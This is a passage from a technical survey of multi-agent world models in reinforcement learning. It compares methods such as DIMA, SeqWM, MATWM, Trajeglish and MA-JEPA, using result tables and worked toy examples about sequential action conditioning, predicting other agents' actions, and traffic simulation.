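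Each step then handles only one agent's possible actions, so Zhang and colleagues say the difficulty of modelling grows linearly with the number of agents. They still expect problems when there are hundreds of agents, and suggest grouping the agents.

### Results with limited data

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on rollouts of 15 imagined steps and tested them in the real simulators. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo (MAMuJoCo), several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot, such as one joint each for the six agents in HalfCheetah 6x1. In Bi-DexHands, two agents each control a simulated hand with 26 degrees of freedom. The researchers allowed 1 million steps of real experience in MAMuJoCo and 300,000 in Bi-DexHands.

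The experiments compared DIMA with two earlier world models, MAMBA and MARIE, and three model-free methods, MAPPO, HAPPO and HASAC. The table gives the average total reward per episode over four training runs.

| Task | DIMA | MARIE | MAMBA | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 4,881 | 4,471 | 1,314 | 1,716 |
| Ant 4x2 | 4,766 | 1,173 | 1,618 | 1,917 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 6,370 | 4,045 | 2,813 | 3,196 |
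| HalfCheetah 3x2 | 6,175 | 2,380 | 3,029 | 3,402 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 5,643 | 1,738 | 1,848 | 2,939 |
| Walker 2x3 | 3,329 | 2,822 | 124 | 1,135 |
| Walker 3x2 | 4,084 | 604 | 466 | 1,004 |
| Open a bottle cap | 259.9 | – | 203.8 | 210.9 |
| Open a door inward | 290.4 | – | 225.0 | 246.3 |
| Open a door outward | 367.1 | – | 177.4 | 221.9 |
| Remove a pen cap | 24.4 | – | 4.3 | 0.0 |

MARIE has no results on the hand tasks because it ran out of memory. The paper labels the last row as a second bottle-cap result, but it presumably shows the pen task, which has no other row. DIMA had the highest average on every task, although its lead over MARIE on Ant 2x4 and Walker 2x3 was smaller than the variation between runs.

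These comparisons do not isolate the effect of adding actions one at a time, because DIMA also differs from MAMBA and MARIE in using diffusion and in predicting the whole environment's state instead of each agent's observations. In a separate ablation, Zhang and colleagues compared DIMA with a conventional version that receives all agents' actions at once. The two performed about equally well on average, but DIMA's final results varied less. DIMA's large lead over the earlier world models therefore probably comes mostly from other parts of its design. The lower variance may be a real benefit of the sequential method, but four runs per task are few for comparing variances.

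Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the actions mattered. For 100 recorded segments from Ant 2x4, they generated rollouts with the agents' actions in three orders: 1-1-2-2, 2-2-1-1 and 2-1-1-2. The prediction errors were similar for all three, and in an example rollout, visible differences appeared only at step 12. But a model that ignores the actions would also pass this test, since their order can't affect its predictions.

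### An outcome that needs both actions

DIMA can learn how two actions combine only if information about both reaches some denoising step. According to the paper's pseudocode, the denoiser receives one agent's current action and a short history of states and joint actions. The joint actions in that history stop at the previous time step, so the denoiser does not receive the current joint action. An appendix describes the history more loosely, in a way that could include the current joint action, but according to the same appendix, the model still reveals the current actions one at a time.

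The following analysis, which is not from Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the pseudocode is correct. It would not apply to an implementation that gives the denoiser the full current joint action.

Take the XOR rule again, under which the blocks fall off the table if exactly one of two agents lifts. When each agent lifts independently half the time, neither action alone gives any information about the result. The added noise does not depend on the actions either, so a single action does not help the denoiser. Write the next state as +1 if the blocks fall and −1 if they stay on. For both agents and both actions, the denoiser with the lowest possible error is:

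D(x, σ) = tanh(x / σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. The formula contains no action, so the denoiser makes the same predictions whatever the agents do. Starting from random noise, it generates falling blocks half the time for each of the four joint actions. More training data, extra denoising steps or a different order would not change this.

Assumption 1 alone would allow a solution in which the first step encodes A's action in the partly denoised state and the second combines it with B's. But DIMA's training requires the partly denoised state to resemble the real next state with noise added, and that noisy state contains no information about A's action unless B's is also known.

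The same problem can arise without an XOR rule. At best, DIMA's method narrows the prediction to outcomes that are possible given each action separately. The table shows what perfectly trained denoisers would generate when both agents act. It assumes that each agent in the training data acts half the time, independently of the other, that denoising uses many small steps, and that little noise remains in the last few steps.

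| Rule | Correct outcome when both agents act | Outcome with one action per step |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot moves itself one cell | Both robots move | Both robots move |
| Each push moves the crate one cell | Crate moves 2 cells | Crate moves 1 or 2 cells, equally often |
| The crate moves one cell only if both push | Crate moves 1 cell | Crate moves 0 or 1 cells, equally often |
| Blocks fall if exactly one agent lifts | Blocks stay on | Blocks fall or stay on, equally often |

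The method works in the first row because each action determines a separate part of the next state, and the partly denoised state carries that part forward. It fails in the second row because both pushes change the position of the same crate, even though the pushes have no interaction effect.

This may help explain why DIMA performs well in MAMuJoCo. Each agent controls its own joints, and over one short time step an action mainly affects the joints it drives. Correlations between the agents' actions can help too. If B almost always pushes when A does, A's action predicts B's well, and the denoiser's average is nearly right. But that average, like a local model's, becomes outdated when B's policy changes.

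DIMA predicts rewards with a separate network that receives the full joint action. That network could learn that the team earns a point when exactly one agent lifts, while the denoiser still generates the wrong position for the blocks. The policy would then continue its imagined rollout from the wrong state.

### Passing plans from one robot to the next

SeqWM passes earlier agents' actions on explicitly. In this system, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models*, each robot has its own world model:

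ẑᵢ′ = Dᵢ(zᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ)

Here zᵢ is robot i's latent state, ẑᵢ′ is the prediction of that state at the next time step, and eᵢ is a message containing the planned actions and predicted latent states of all the robots before robot i. The first robot receives an empty message. Each robot copies its own plan into a reserved place in the message and passes it on.

The robots plan in the same order. Robot 1 samples several hundred three-step action sequences and scores them using its model and a learned estimate of later rewards. It then samples more sequences similar to the best ones. After a few repetitions, it sends its plan to robot 2, which plans around it. In one Bi-DexHands task, the throwing hand sends its plan to the catching hand, which lowers and opens before the object arrives.

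During training, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the robots and randomly dropped some messages so that the models would learn to cope with interruptions. They compared SeqWM with HASAC, MAPPO, MARIE and MAT, a method that chooses agents' actions in sequence without a world model. SeqWM learned faster and reached higher final scores in the Bi-DexHands tasks. Its success rate also quickly approached 100% in two tasks with simulated four-legged robots: passing through a narrow gate and herding another robot.

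Zhao and colleagues also ran the system on two real four-legged robots. The robots pushed a box 1.2 metres wide, took turns going through a one-metre gate, and herded a wheeled robot into a target area. The paper shows the robots' paths in these runs but gives no success rates.

Zhao and colleagues tested prediction accuracy separately, using data from random actions in the bottle-cap task so that the models could not rely on the agents' habits. They trained sequential, centralised and decentralised models of equal size on 50,000 steps and tested them on another 1,000. The sequential and centralised models had similarly low errors, and the decentralised model did much worse. This is good evidence that passing information between the two hands' models helps. But the first model in the sequence doesn't receive the second hand's action, and an average over both hands may hide its errors. Reporting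 the error for each position in the sequence would show how much this matters.

To see whether the plans themselves helped, Zhao and colleagues removed the messages but kept each agent's world model, and performance fell. It fell further when they removed the world models and let the agents exchange only single-step messages.

The robots can plan in sequence without waiting for each other. Each robot stores the latest multi-step plan it has received and uses that while the others are still planning. A stored plan may be out of date, however, if the robot that sent it has since changed its plan. With the default settings, one planning step took 12.8 milliseconds on a single graphics processor in the bottle-cap task.

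### When the order creates a false priority

The order does no harm if the model receives every action before predicting any part of the next state. It is also harmless if the actions affect separate things, or if the environment executes them in that order, as in a simulator that always moves Alice before Bob.

Problems arise when the model predicts one agent's result before it receives another's action. Suppose A and B can each enter an empty cell, but neither enters if both try. In the data, B tries half the time, independently of A. When A tries, a model that predicts A's result first, from A's action alone, puts A in the cell half the time, even if B also tries. If A also tries half the time in the data, a model that predicts B's result first makes the same mistake with B. The prediction for the same joint action then depends on which agent's result the model predicts first.

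Choosing the order at random removes the bias towards A, but the model still puts someone in the cell half the time. A random order is correct if the environment executes the moves one at a time in random order, as in Littman's soccer game, and if each step of the model predicts the effect of one move.

The order can also affect the robots' decisions. In the box-pushing problem, the large box earns 100 points but needs two robots, while the small one earns 10. If robot 1 plans first and expects robot 2 to help with the large box less than 10% of the time, it will choose the small one. Robot 2 may be willing to help, but it plans too late to change robot 1's choice. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SeqWM cannot adjust the order while the robots are working, which may hurt performance when their roles change. They also designed it only for robots that share a reward. A rival that received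 the first robot's plan could use it to block that robot.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) uses SeqWM as a baseline in a set of simple simulated tasks with several agents. Other recent designs don't put the agents in order. *MA-WAM* (2026) uses attention to condition all the agents' proposed plans on one another at the same time, then ranks the resulting joint plans with a world model. *Gamma-World* predicts all the players' views together and labels the players in a way that makes them interchangeable.

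## Predicting how other agents will respond

At each step of a rollout, a program that plans for agent A also needs the action of every other agent. With one other agent, B, it can get that action by running B's actual policy:

b ~ π_B(b | s), then s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a and b are the two agents' actions, and ~ means "sampled from". This keeps B's policy separate from the dynamics but requires access to that policy. A developer who trains both agents has that access, but a self-driving car does not have the policies of the drivers around it.

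The program can instead learn a predictor of B's actions, π̂_B, from records of what B did:

b ~ π̂_B(b | s), then s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, b)

Or it can leave B's action out and use a local model:

s′ ~ P_A(s′ | s, a)

The local model absorbs B's behaviour, because it learns the joint dynamics averaged over B's past choices.

### Three steps at a narrow doorway

Suppose A and B face each other across a doorway that only one of them can use at a time. A advances at every step until it gets through. A passes if B yields, but if B also advances, they block each other and neither moves. B chooses again at each step, yielding with probability 0.9 under its old policy and 0.2 under its new one.

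A fails to pass within three steps only if B advances three times in a row. A's chance of passing is therefore 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 under the old policy and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 under the new one.

| B's policy | A passes by step 1 | By step 2 | By step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| New | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.488 |

Now suppose that all the training data come from the old policy and B has just switched to the new one.

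| How the rollout includes B | Predicted chance that A passes within three steps | What the developer has to update |
|---|---|---|
| Runs B's actual policy | 0.488 | Nothing, if the program has the new policy |
| Uses a learned predictor of B's actions | 0.999 | The predictor |
| Uses a local model that absorbs B | 0.999 | The local model |

When B's behaviour changes, the dynamics model doesn't need retraining, because two agents who both advance still block each other. The predictor can be updated from records of B's choices alone. With 100 records, the estimated probability that B yields has a standard error of 0.04. A local model has to relearn every prediction that B's behaviour affects.

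However, the training data must include the actions the new policy will take. The old B advanced in 10% of steps, so 1,000 recorded steps contain about 100 blocked attempts. If the old B had always yielded, the data would contain none.

B's choices may also depend on its earlier ones. Suppose the new B decides once per encounter, yielding at every step in 20% of encounters and never yielding in the rest. A's chance of passing in the first step is still 0.2, but trying again does not help, so its chance over three steps is also 0.2, instead of the 0.488 it would be if B chose independently at each step. A predictor needs B's earlier choices as input to learn this.

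### Reusing a world model with new players

In *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2023) tested whether a world model remains useful when another player's policy changes. In their game, Harvest, two players pick apples in an orchard, and apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. They trained a world model on a million recorded transitions, then used it to train a new player against an opponent whose policy was absent from the data. The program ran the opponent's policy directly, so it did not have to predict the opponent's choices.

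With the same amount of real experience, a player trained without the world model earned an average reward of 23.00, while one that first practised in the model earned 31.17. The average rose to 44.31 when the player also kept practising in the model and used it to compare actions before each move. A player that used the model only to compare actions averaged 9.98. Smith and Wellman suspect that early practice helps because it teaches the player to evaluate the situations the model predicts.

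The data also had to include different ways of playing. A model trained on two highly competitive policies predicted observations best, but it identified only 26% of the rewards, because competitive players leave few apples in the orchard to pick. Adding games by a random player raised this to 37%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

To find a varied set of policies, Smith and Wellman used an empirical game, a table of estimated scores for combinations of policies. An existing method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), finds a stable mixture of the policies in the table, trains a new policy to do well against it, adds that policy to the table and repeats. Each new policy changes how the players behave but not how apples grow. Smith and Wellman's version, Dyna-PSRO, therefore trains one world model on the games PSRO already requires and reuses it to train each new policy.

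Regret here is the total amount that players could gain by switching to other policies found by either method. In Harvest, Dyna-PSRO reached zero regret after 3.2 million experiences, each a sequence of 20 transitions. PSRO alone got no lower than 5.45 in 20 million experiences. In a version with image observations, Dyna-PSRO reached 0.89 after 5.12 million experiences. PSRO was at 6.42 at that point and finished at 2.50.

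These results support keeping policies and dynamics separate, but the world model needed every player's observations during training. It also could not replace the real games used to fill in the table. When Smith and Wellman estimated the scores from rollouts alone, accumulated prediction errors made the estimates inaccurate.

### Choosing how long to trust each prediction

*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced AORPO, a method in which each agent combines learned predictors of the other agents with occasional access to their real policies. Each agent learns a dynamics model that takes the joint action as input, and a separate predictor for each of the other agents. The paper calls all the other agents opponents, even when they are teammates.

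A rollout starts from a real state and lasts k steps. For opponent j, the program uses the learned predictor for the first nⱼ steps:

nⱼ = k × (smallest error of any predictor) / (error of j's predictor), rounded down

For the remaining steps, the program sends the simulated state to the real opponent, which replies with the action it would take there. If k is 10 and the predictors for three opponents have errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, the program uses them for 10, 5 and 2 steps.

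Zhang and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much an agent's reward in the model can differ from its reward in the real environment. The part due to the opponent predictors is proportional to (k + 1) times the sum of their errors. In this example, that value is 11 × 0.40 = 4.4. With the adaptive lengths, it falls to 11 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.9. The part due to errors in the dynamics model stays the same.

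Experiments with the method used small simulated tasks with two or three cooperating agents, and some competitive games. In a navigation task, adaptive rollouts stayed closer to the real trajectories than rollouts that used predicted actions throughout. The agents also reached the same performance with fewer interactions than when they always asked the real opponents for their actions.

The rule only compares predictors with one another. If all of them are equally bad, the program still uses every one for the full k steps, so the developer has to choose k carefully. The method also needs the other agents to answer questions about imaginary situations. Teammates may do this, but a rival has little reason to answer honestly.

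### Predicting teammates while absorbing their effects

MATWM (Multi-Agent Transformer World Model) predicts teammates' actions but still uses a local model of the environment. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for agents that cannot communicate. Its teammate predictor takes the history of one agent's latent states and outputs a probability for each action that each teammate might take. It learns by comparing these probabilities with the actions the teammates really took:

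loss = −Σ log p̂ᵢ(aᵢ)

The sum runs over the teammates, and p̂ᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability that the predictor assigned to teammate i's actual action. Teammates often act almost at random early in training, so the program does not use this loss to train the encoder that computes latent states.

The agent's policy and its critic, the network that estimates later rewards, both receive the predicted probabilities. But the part of MATWM that predicts the next latent state receives only the agent's own latent states and actions. At the doorway, the action predictor could learn that B now yields 20% of the time and supply that probability to A's policy, while the imagined environment still let A through 90% of the time.

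MATWM reduces this problem, but doesn't eliminate it, by training the world model mostly on recent experience. Performance still dipped at times during training, and Deihim and colleagues suspect that the world model had temporarily fallen behind the agents' changing policies.

They also removed the teammate predictor and the preference for recent experience, one at a time. The first three tasks in the table are StarCraft battles, scored by the percentage won. The other two are games scored by reward.

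| Task | Full MATWM | Without teammate predictor | Without preference for recent experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| 8m | 65.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| so_many_baneling | 74.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| Pistonball | 92.6 | 90.3 | 85.1 |

The predictor helped most in the larger battles, where agents have to coordinate closely. It did not help in Cooperative Pong, where Deihim and colleagues think following the ball matters more than anticipating the other player. Removing the predictor seems to have stopped the rest of MATWM from learning, which would explain the two zeros. The battles themselves may not require teammate prediction, since three methods with neither a world model nor a teammate predictor won between 38% and 60% of their 8m battles after the same amount of experience.

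### Averaging over many possible partners

A local model can learn the behaviour of many policies instead of just one team's. CASTLE, a method from Martinez and colleagues, works this way. It restarts a simulator from recorded states and tries each of an agent's five actions in four five-step rollouts, drawing anew for each rollout from policies that range from random to skilled.

Suppose that half of the collected policies behave like the old B at the doorway and half like the new one. If A keeps advancing, the average chance that it passes within three steps is (0.999 + 0.488) / 2, or about 0.74. This is a sensible prediction for an unknown partner, but it is too high for the new B. The program draws policies from the whole collection regardless of which ones produced the recorded history, so training does little to teach the model to recognise its partner.

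The world models are frozen before the agents start to learn. Early on, the predicted consequences influence which actions each agent prefers, but this influence fades to zero. Martinez and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the data used to train the world models. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Task | Best method without CASTLE | CASTLE, data from the other two tasks | With random play from this task added | With random and intermediate play added |
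|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 78.07 | 72.41 | 72.19 | 88.74 |
| Spread | 86.11 | 84.72 | 81.48 | 92.57 |
| Adversary | 105.48 | 105.19 | 103.40 | 105.81 |

CASTLE beat the best other method only when its data included reasonably competent play from the same task. It ranks actions by how close they would bring the agent to its targets, and without data from the task, these rankings were nearly useless in Tag and Spread. The agents' own learning can correct for bad advice once CASTLE's influence fades, but until then CASTLE cannot identify which of its predictions are reliable.

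### What if the other drivers had reacted?

Suppose a driving log shows car A braking before a narrow bridge while car B comes across from the other side. An investigator wants to know what would have happened if A had accelerated. The investigator could keep B's movements as recorded and change only A's. This can show whether there was enough room for A, but the replayed B will drive into A even if a real driver would have braked. Letting B react requires a model of B's policy.

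Over a very short period the two versions have similar answers, because drivers need about a second to react. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies one-second predictions in which the other road users move exactly as before, and finds that driving world models often fail even at this easier version.

The usual method gives the model the video up to the moment of the change, along with the car's alternative path. It leaves out what the log shows happening next:

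direct prediction: P(Y | H, a′)

counterfactual prediction: P(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

H is the history before the change, a′ is the alternative path, and F⁺ is the rest of the recorded video. Y is the predicted video, and Y_a′ is the video the camera would have recorded in the same episode if the car had followed a′. If a red car comes out of a side street just after the history ends, a direct prediction may show an empty street, which is plausible but doesn't match this episode, where the red car was about to appear.

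Real events can't be replayed under different conditions, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator. They ran each of 186 cases three times: as recorded, with the alternative path, and with the alternative path but without the event, such as a car pulling out. They then scored each predicted video by its similarity to the videos from the last two runs. A score of 1 means the prediction matches the video with the event, 0 means it matches the video without the event, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

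Direct predictions from two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, had average similarity scores between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and on which of two image-comparison networks did the scoring. The researchers then moved pixels from the rest of the recorded video to where the camera would have seen them from the alternative path and had the same models fill in the gaps, which raised the averages to between 0.64 and 0.70.

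Nearly all of this gain came from moving the pixels, since the averages were already between 0.65 and 0.68 before the models filled in anything further. This is strong evidence that the direct predictions failed because they lacked information about the episode. The result does not show that the models can predict how drivers respond, because every other road user followed a fixed script. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down, but keeps walking in the transferred video.

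A world model may be able to use the recorded outcome and still let other agents react. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) defines a counterfactual world model as P(s′ | s, a, o), where o is an observed transition. The model infers what it can from o about the chance events behind the recorded outcome, then predicts what a different action would have led to under the same events. If the environment includes other drivers, the model can predict how they would respond to the new action while preserving any traits it inferred from the log, such as an unusual willingness to give way.

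Kim and colleagues proved that such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one when chance affects the outcome more than the action does. However, several accounts of how chance works can fit the same data and lead to different conclusions about a particular episode. This is harmless for their purpose of improving a policy on average, but it would matter to someone deciding who was to blame for a crash.

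### Sampling drivers' moves within the same time step

A simulator in which every road user can react needs a policy for each one, and its designers have to decide whether to sample the moves independently. When two cars reach a junction together and either is equally likely to go first, independent sampling means that half the time both go or both wait, as with the two robots and the empty cell. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on finding paths for many agents, points out that policies that learn from an expert have the same problem.

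*Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) gives several reasons why real drivers' moves within a time step can depend on one another, even though the drivers choose separately. Logs record positions only at intervals, so a driver who reacts to another between two recordings appears to act at the same time. The logs usually leave out eye contact and turn signals, which are hidden common causes like the shared signal in the crate example. Drivers may also have settled who goes first before the recording began.

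Trajeglish, their traffic simulator, therefore chooses the moves one at a time:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | h) = P(a₁ | h) × P(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | h, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The history h contains the map and everything that happened before the current time step. At the junction, the simulator first samples whether car 1 goes, then gives car 2 the opposite choice. The simulator represents each move as one of 384 short template movements, which reproduce the recorded positions to within about a centimetre on average. A self-driving system under test can choose its own car's move first, and the simulated drivers then take it into account.

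Philion and colleagues compared Trajeglish with a version that could not use the moves other agents had already chosen in the current time step. Trajeglish had fewer vehicle collisions in every setting, and the benefit was clearest when the simulation started from a single recorded time step. With more than four time steps of history, the other agents' current moves added much less information, probably because earlier movements show who is about to go.

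They also found that when the other cars were replayed from a log, a simulated car followed its original path more closely if it moved last in each time step, after seeing the others' recorded moves. Those moves contained clues about what the original driver had done, so a good match with the log is weak evidence that a simulated driver can respond to new behaviour.

In 2023, Trajeglish took first place in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. Its overall score of 0.5339 was 3.3% better than the previous best, and its interaction score was 9.9% better.

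Many later simulators instead sample each road user's move independently, given the shared history. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) and *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) both do this, multiplying the separate probabilities to get the joint probability. *UniMM* (2025) argues that this is reasonable if the simulator updates often enough, and uses intervals of half a second. But a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time, which is enough to enter a junction. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) makes the same assumption for efficiency when it moves existing road users, but adds new ones one at a time.

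Trajeglish is also far from the top of the current rankings. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865 for its own simulator and 0.7857 for RLFTSim, while *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists the simulator SMART-R1 at 0.7855. Trajeglish's original score is not directly comparable with these because the challenge has changed its scoring, so *RLFTSim* (2026) recalculates older results with the 2025 weights. The simulators also differ in many other ways, so the rankings do not show whether sampling moves together still helps.

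A high realism score does not guarantee that simulated drivers avoid one another. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a small version of SMART, which samples each road user's move independently, had the highest realism score of the methods compared, at 0.755, but it collided more often than the drivers trained by self-play.

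## Training and planning inside the model

When agents train inside a world model, the program repeats three steps. This version comes from MATWM, the model with a teammate predictor by Deihim and colleagues:

1. The agents act in the real environment with their current policies, and the program records what happens.
2. The program trains the world model on the records.
3. The program starts rollouts from recorded situations and uses the predicted results to improve the policies.

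The agents then collect new records with the improved policies. In MATWM, they act at random until each has 1,000 records. From then on, the program updates the model and the policies after every real step.

The program can generate many imagined steps from each real one. Deihim and colleagues report near-optimal play after as few as 50,000 real steps. MBVD, an earlier multi-agent world model, often needed more than a million steps to reach the level of play that recent models reach in fewer than 100,000.

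### Imagining together and acting alone

The main design problem is that the model needs every agent's actions to make predictions, but each policy usually has to run on only its own agent's information.

In MAMBA (Egorov and Shpilman, 2022), each agent has a local model, and an attention layer gives it the relevant parts of the team's observations and actions. During real play, the agents depend on sending each other short messages to keep their models up to date. According to *Models as Agents* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), MAMBA was the first model-based method to improve on the sample efficiency of model-free methods about tenfold in StarCraft. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) continues MAMBA's approach, with world models that take in teammates' messages as well as an agent's own observations and actions.

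MABL (2024) separates global latent variables from local ones. The global variables let the whole team's information improve the world model during training, while the policies stay decentralised.

MARIE (2024) gives each agent a local transformer, a network that processes sequences. A central module condenses the whole team's information and adds it to each agent's sequence. *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation Are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* presents this as a compromise between a central model that scales badly and local models that go out of date. The policies train on reconstructed observations, so real observations can replace imagined ones during play. But Kaplowitz and colleagues point out that these policies do not receive the model's summary of the agent's earlier observations. Deihim and colleagues describe MARIE's improvement over MAMBA in StarCraft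 as marginal, though MARIE used much less memory.

Another option is to use the rollouts to estimate values. *Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings* (Wang and Meger, 2026) does this with a system called MMSA. Its world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the joint action. A mixing network combines the imagined states with each agent's estimate of its own action's value to produce an estimate for the team. MMSA uses this network only during training. Afterwards, each agent compares its actions using its own estimates. Wang and Meger report that MMSA matched or beat the methods they compared it with in StarCraft, simulated robot control and a food-collecting game.

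*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* (2026) introduced DMAWM, a world model designed to make imagined latent states resemble the ones agents will have when they act alone. During real play, a separate module for each agent processes only that agent's information. A shared environment module generates the imagined rollouts and learns to keep the agents' latent states separate in the same way.

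### MA-JEPA's prediction step

MA-JEPA, also from 2026, goes further by using the same local update in imagination and in real play. Agent i's latent state consists of hᵢ, which summarises its earlier latent states and actions, and zᵢ, which adds what the agent has just observed. A prime marks the next time step.

A step of a rollout begins with each agent's policy choosing an action from its own latent state:

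aᵢ ~ π(aᵢ | hᵢ, zᵢ)

The agent's local model, T, then updates the summary from that agent's history alone:

hᵢ′ = T(agent i's latent states and actions so far)

This summary cannot contain the effects of what the teammates have just done. The joint predictor, J, supplies them. It takes every agent's latent state and action, and predicts an encoding of what each agent will observe next:

(ê₁′, …, êₙ′) = J(h₁, z₁, a₁, …, hₙ, zₙ, aₙ)

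Finally, each local model samples the second part of the new latent state:

zᵢ′ ~ q(zᵢ′ | hᵢ′, êᵢ′)

In real play, the agent uses the same function q, but with the encoding of its real observation, E(oᵢ′), in place of the prediction:

zᵢ′ ~ q(zᵢ′ | hᵢ′, E(oᵢ′))

Suppose three attackers fire at the enemy with 10 health. Agent 1's summary records only its own shot. J takes all three shots as input, so it can predict that agent 1 will observe a dead enemy, and q adds this prediction to agent 1's latent state. In a real battle, agent 1 would learn of the death by observing it.

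For this to work, the predicted encodings have to resemble the real ones. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore train J to match the encoder's output for the observation that followed. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the observation, so it need not preserve details that matter only for reconstruction.

The last step may fail when chance decides which of two robots enters a cell. Because q samples each agent's latent state separately, both samples could represent their own robot as having entered. This concern follows from the equations, and the StarCraft results do not show how often it matters.

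Another part of the training may teach the model to predict differences that don't exist. When the model forecasts two or more steps ahead, a penalty encourages it to predict different outcomes for an agent's alternative actions, even if those actions would have the same result. For example, pushing a heavy crate alone may have the same effect as standing still. The rollouts use only one-step predictions, but these are computed from the same features as the longer forecasts, so the penalty may still affect them.

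### StarCraft results

Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with DMAWM and three model-free methods, MAPPO, QMIX and MAT, giving each the same number of real steps. They ran each method up to three times per task and tested each trained team in 100 battles. The table shows the average percentage of battles won, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. It includes only the best model-free result on each task.

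| Task | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3 (2.5) | 95.7 (5.9) | MAPPO, 100.0 (0.0) |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7 (14.5) | 88.0 (7.0) | QMIX, 31.3 (24.5) |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0 (1.0) | 92.0 (4.6) | QMIX, 83.0 (10.1) |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0 (3.0) | 90.0 (4.6) | MAPPO, 20.7 (17.0) |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0 (6.1) | 99.5 (0.7) | MAPPO, 77.0 (7.2) |
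| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0 (7.5) | 95.7 (2.3) | All three, 0.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3 (9.5) | 75.3 (8.9) | All three, 0.0 |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 (3.5) | 50.0 (44.9) | All three, 0.0 |

On the three hardest tasks, at the bottom of the table, both world models won at least half of their battles, while the model-free methods won none. This is strong evidence that world models help when real experience is scarce.

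The table does not show a clear winner between the two world models. MA-JEPA's biggest lead is 16 points, on corridor, but DMAWM's results there varied so much that at least one run must have had a win rate below 20%. If each method had three runs, the standard error of that difference is about 26 points. DMAWM's 22-point lead on 3s_vs_4z is better supported, with a standard error of about 4.5 points.

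To win 3s_vs_4z, agents have to repeatedly approach an enemy, hit it and run away. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that MA-JEPA's five-step rollouts are too short to teach this. However, they ran DMAWM with four-step rollouts, so rollout length alone cannot explain why DMAWM did better than MA-JEPA.

The researchers also tested whether the joint predictor's errors should help train the local models. The joint predictor predicts both the agents' next observations, in encoded form, and outcomes such as the reward and which agents survive. In the full system, errors in both kinds of prediction adjust the local models' features. The table shows the average percentage of battles won across three tasks when they removed one or both of these training signals.

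| Errors that also train the local models | Battles won (%) |
|---|---|
| Observations and outcomes | 77.0 |
| Outcomes only | 71.1 |
| Observations only | 69.8 |
| Neither | 73.9 |

Without the observation errors, MA-JEPA did worse on 2s3z but better on 3s_vs_4z. Removing the outcome errors had the opposite effect on each map, so these changes partly cancel in the averages. The full system scored three points higher than the version with neither, which is a small difference compared with the variation between runs. All four versions kept the joint predictor, so the experiment does not measure how much including the teammates' actions helps.

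Win rates are only indirect evidence that a model predicts the joint dynamics accurately. If a model wrongly predicts that two shots kill the enemy with 10 health, a team whose members all fire at the same target would still win, because the third shot makes up for the mistake. A team can also lose despite having an accurate model if its policies fail to learn from it. And a team can win without a world model, as MAPPO did in every battle on 2s_vs_1sc.

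### How one agent's error spreads

Suppose robots A and B are on a line, with A at 0 metres and B at 8. At each step, B moves halfway towards where A was at the start of the step. In the first step, A tries to move forward 1 metre, but its wheels slip and it stays at 0. Its local model predicts that it reached 1 metre. A then stands still.

| Step | A, real | A, predicted | B, real | B, predicted | Total error |
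|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

B's model is perfect, but B's predicted position is wrong from step 2 onwards because B responds to the wrong position for A. The total error grows by 75% after a single mistake. The mistake can also change what the robots do. If B reaches for a crate as soon as it is within 1.5 metres of A, B reaches one step too early in the rollout, and the robots may no longer push at the same time.

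In *Models as Agents*, Wu and colleagues derived a bound on how far the predicted return, or total discounted reward, can differ from the real one:

|real return − predicted return| ≤ R / (1 − γ)² × [2ε_π + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ εₜ]

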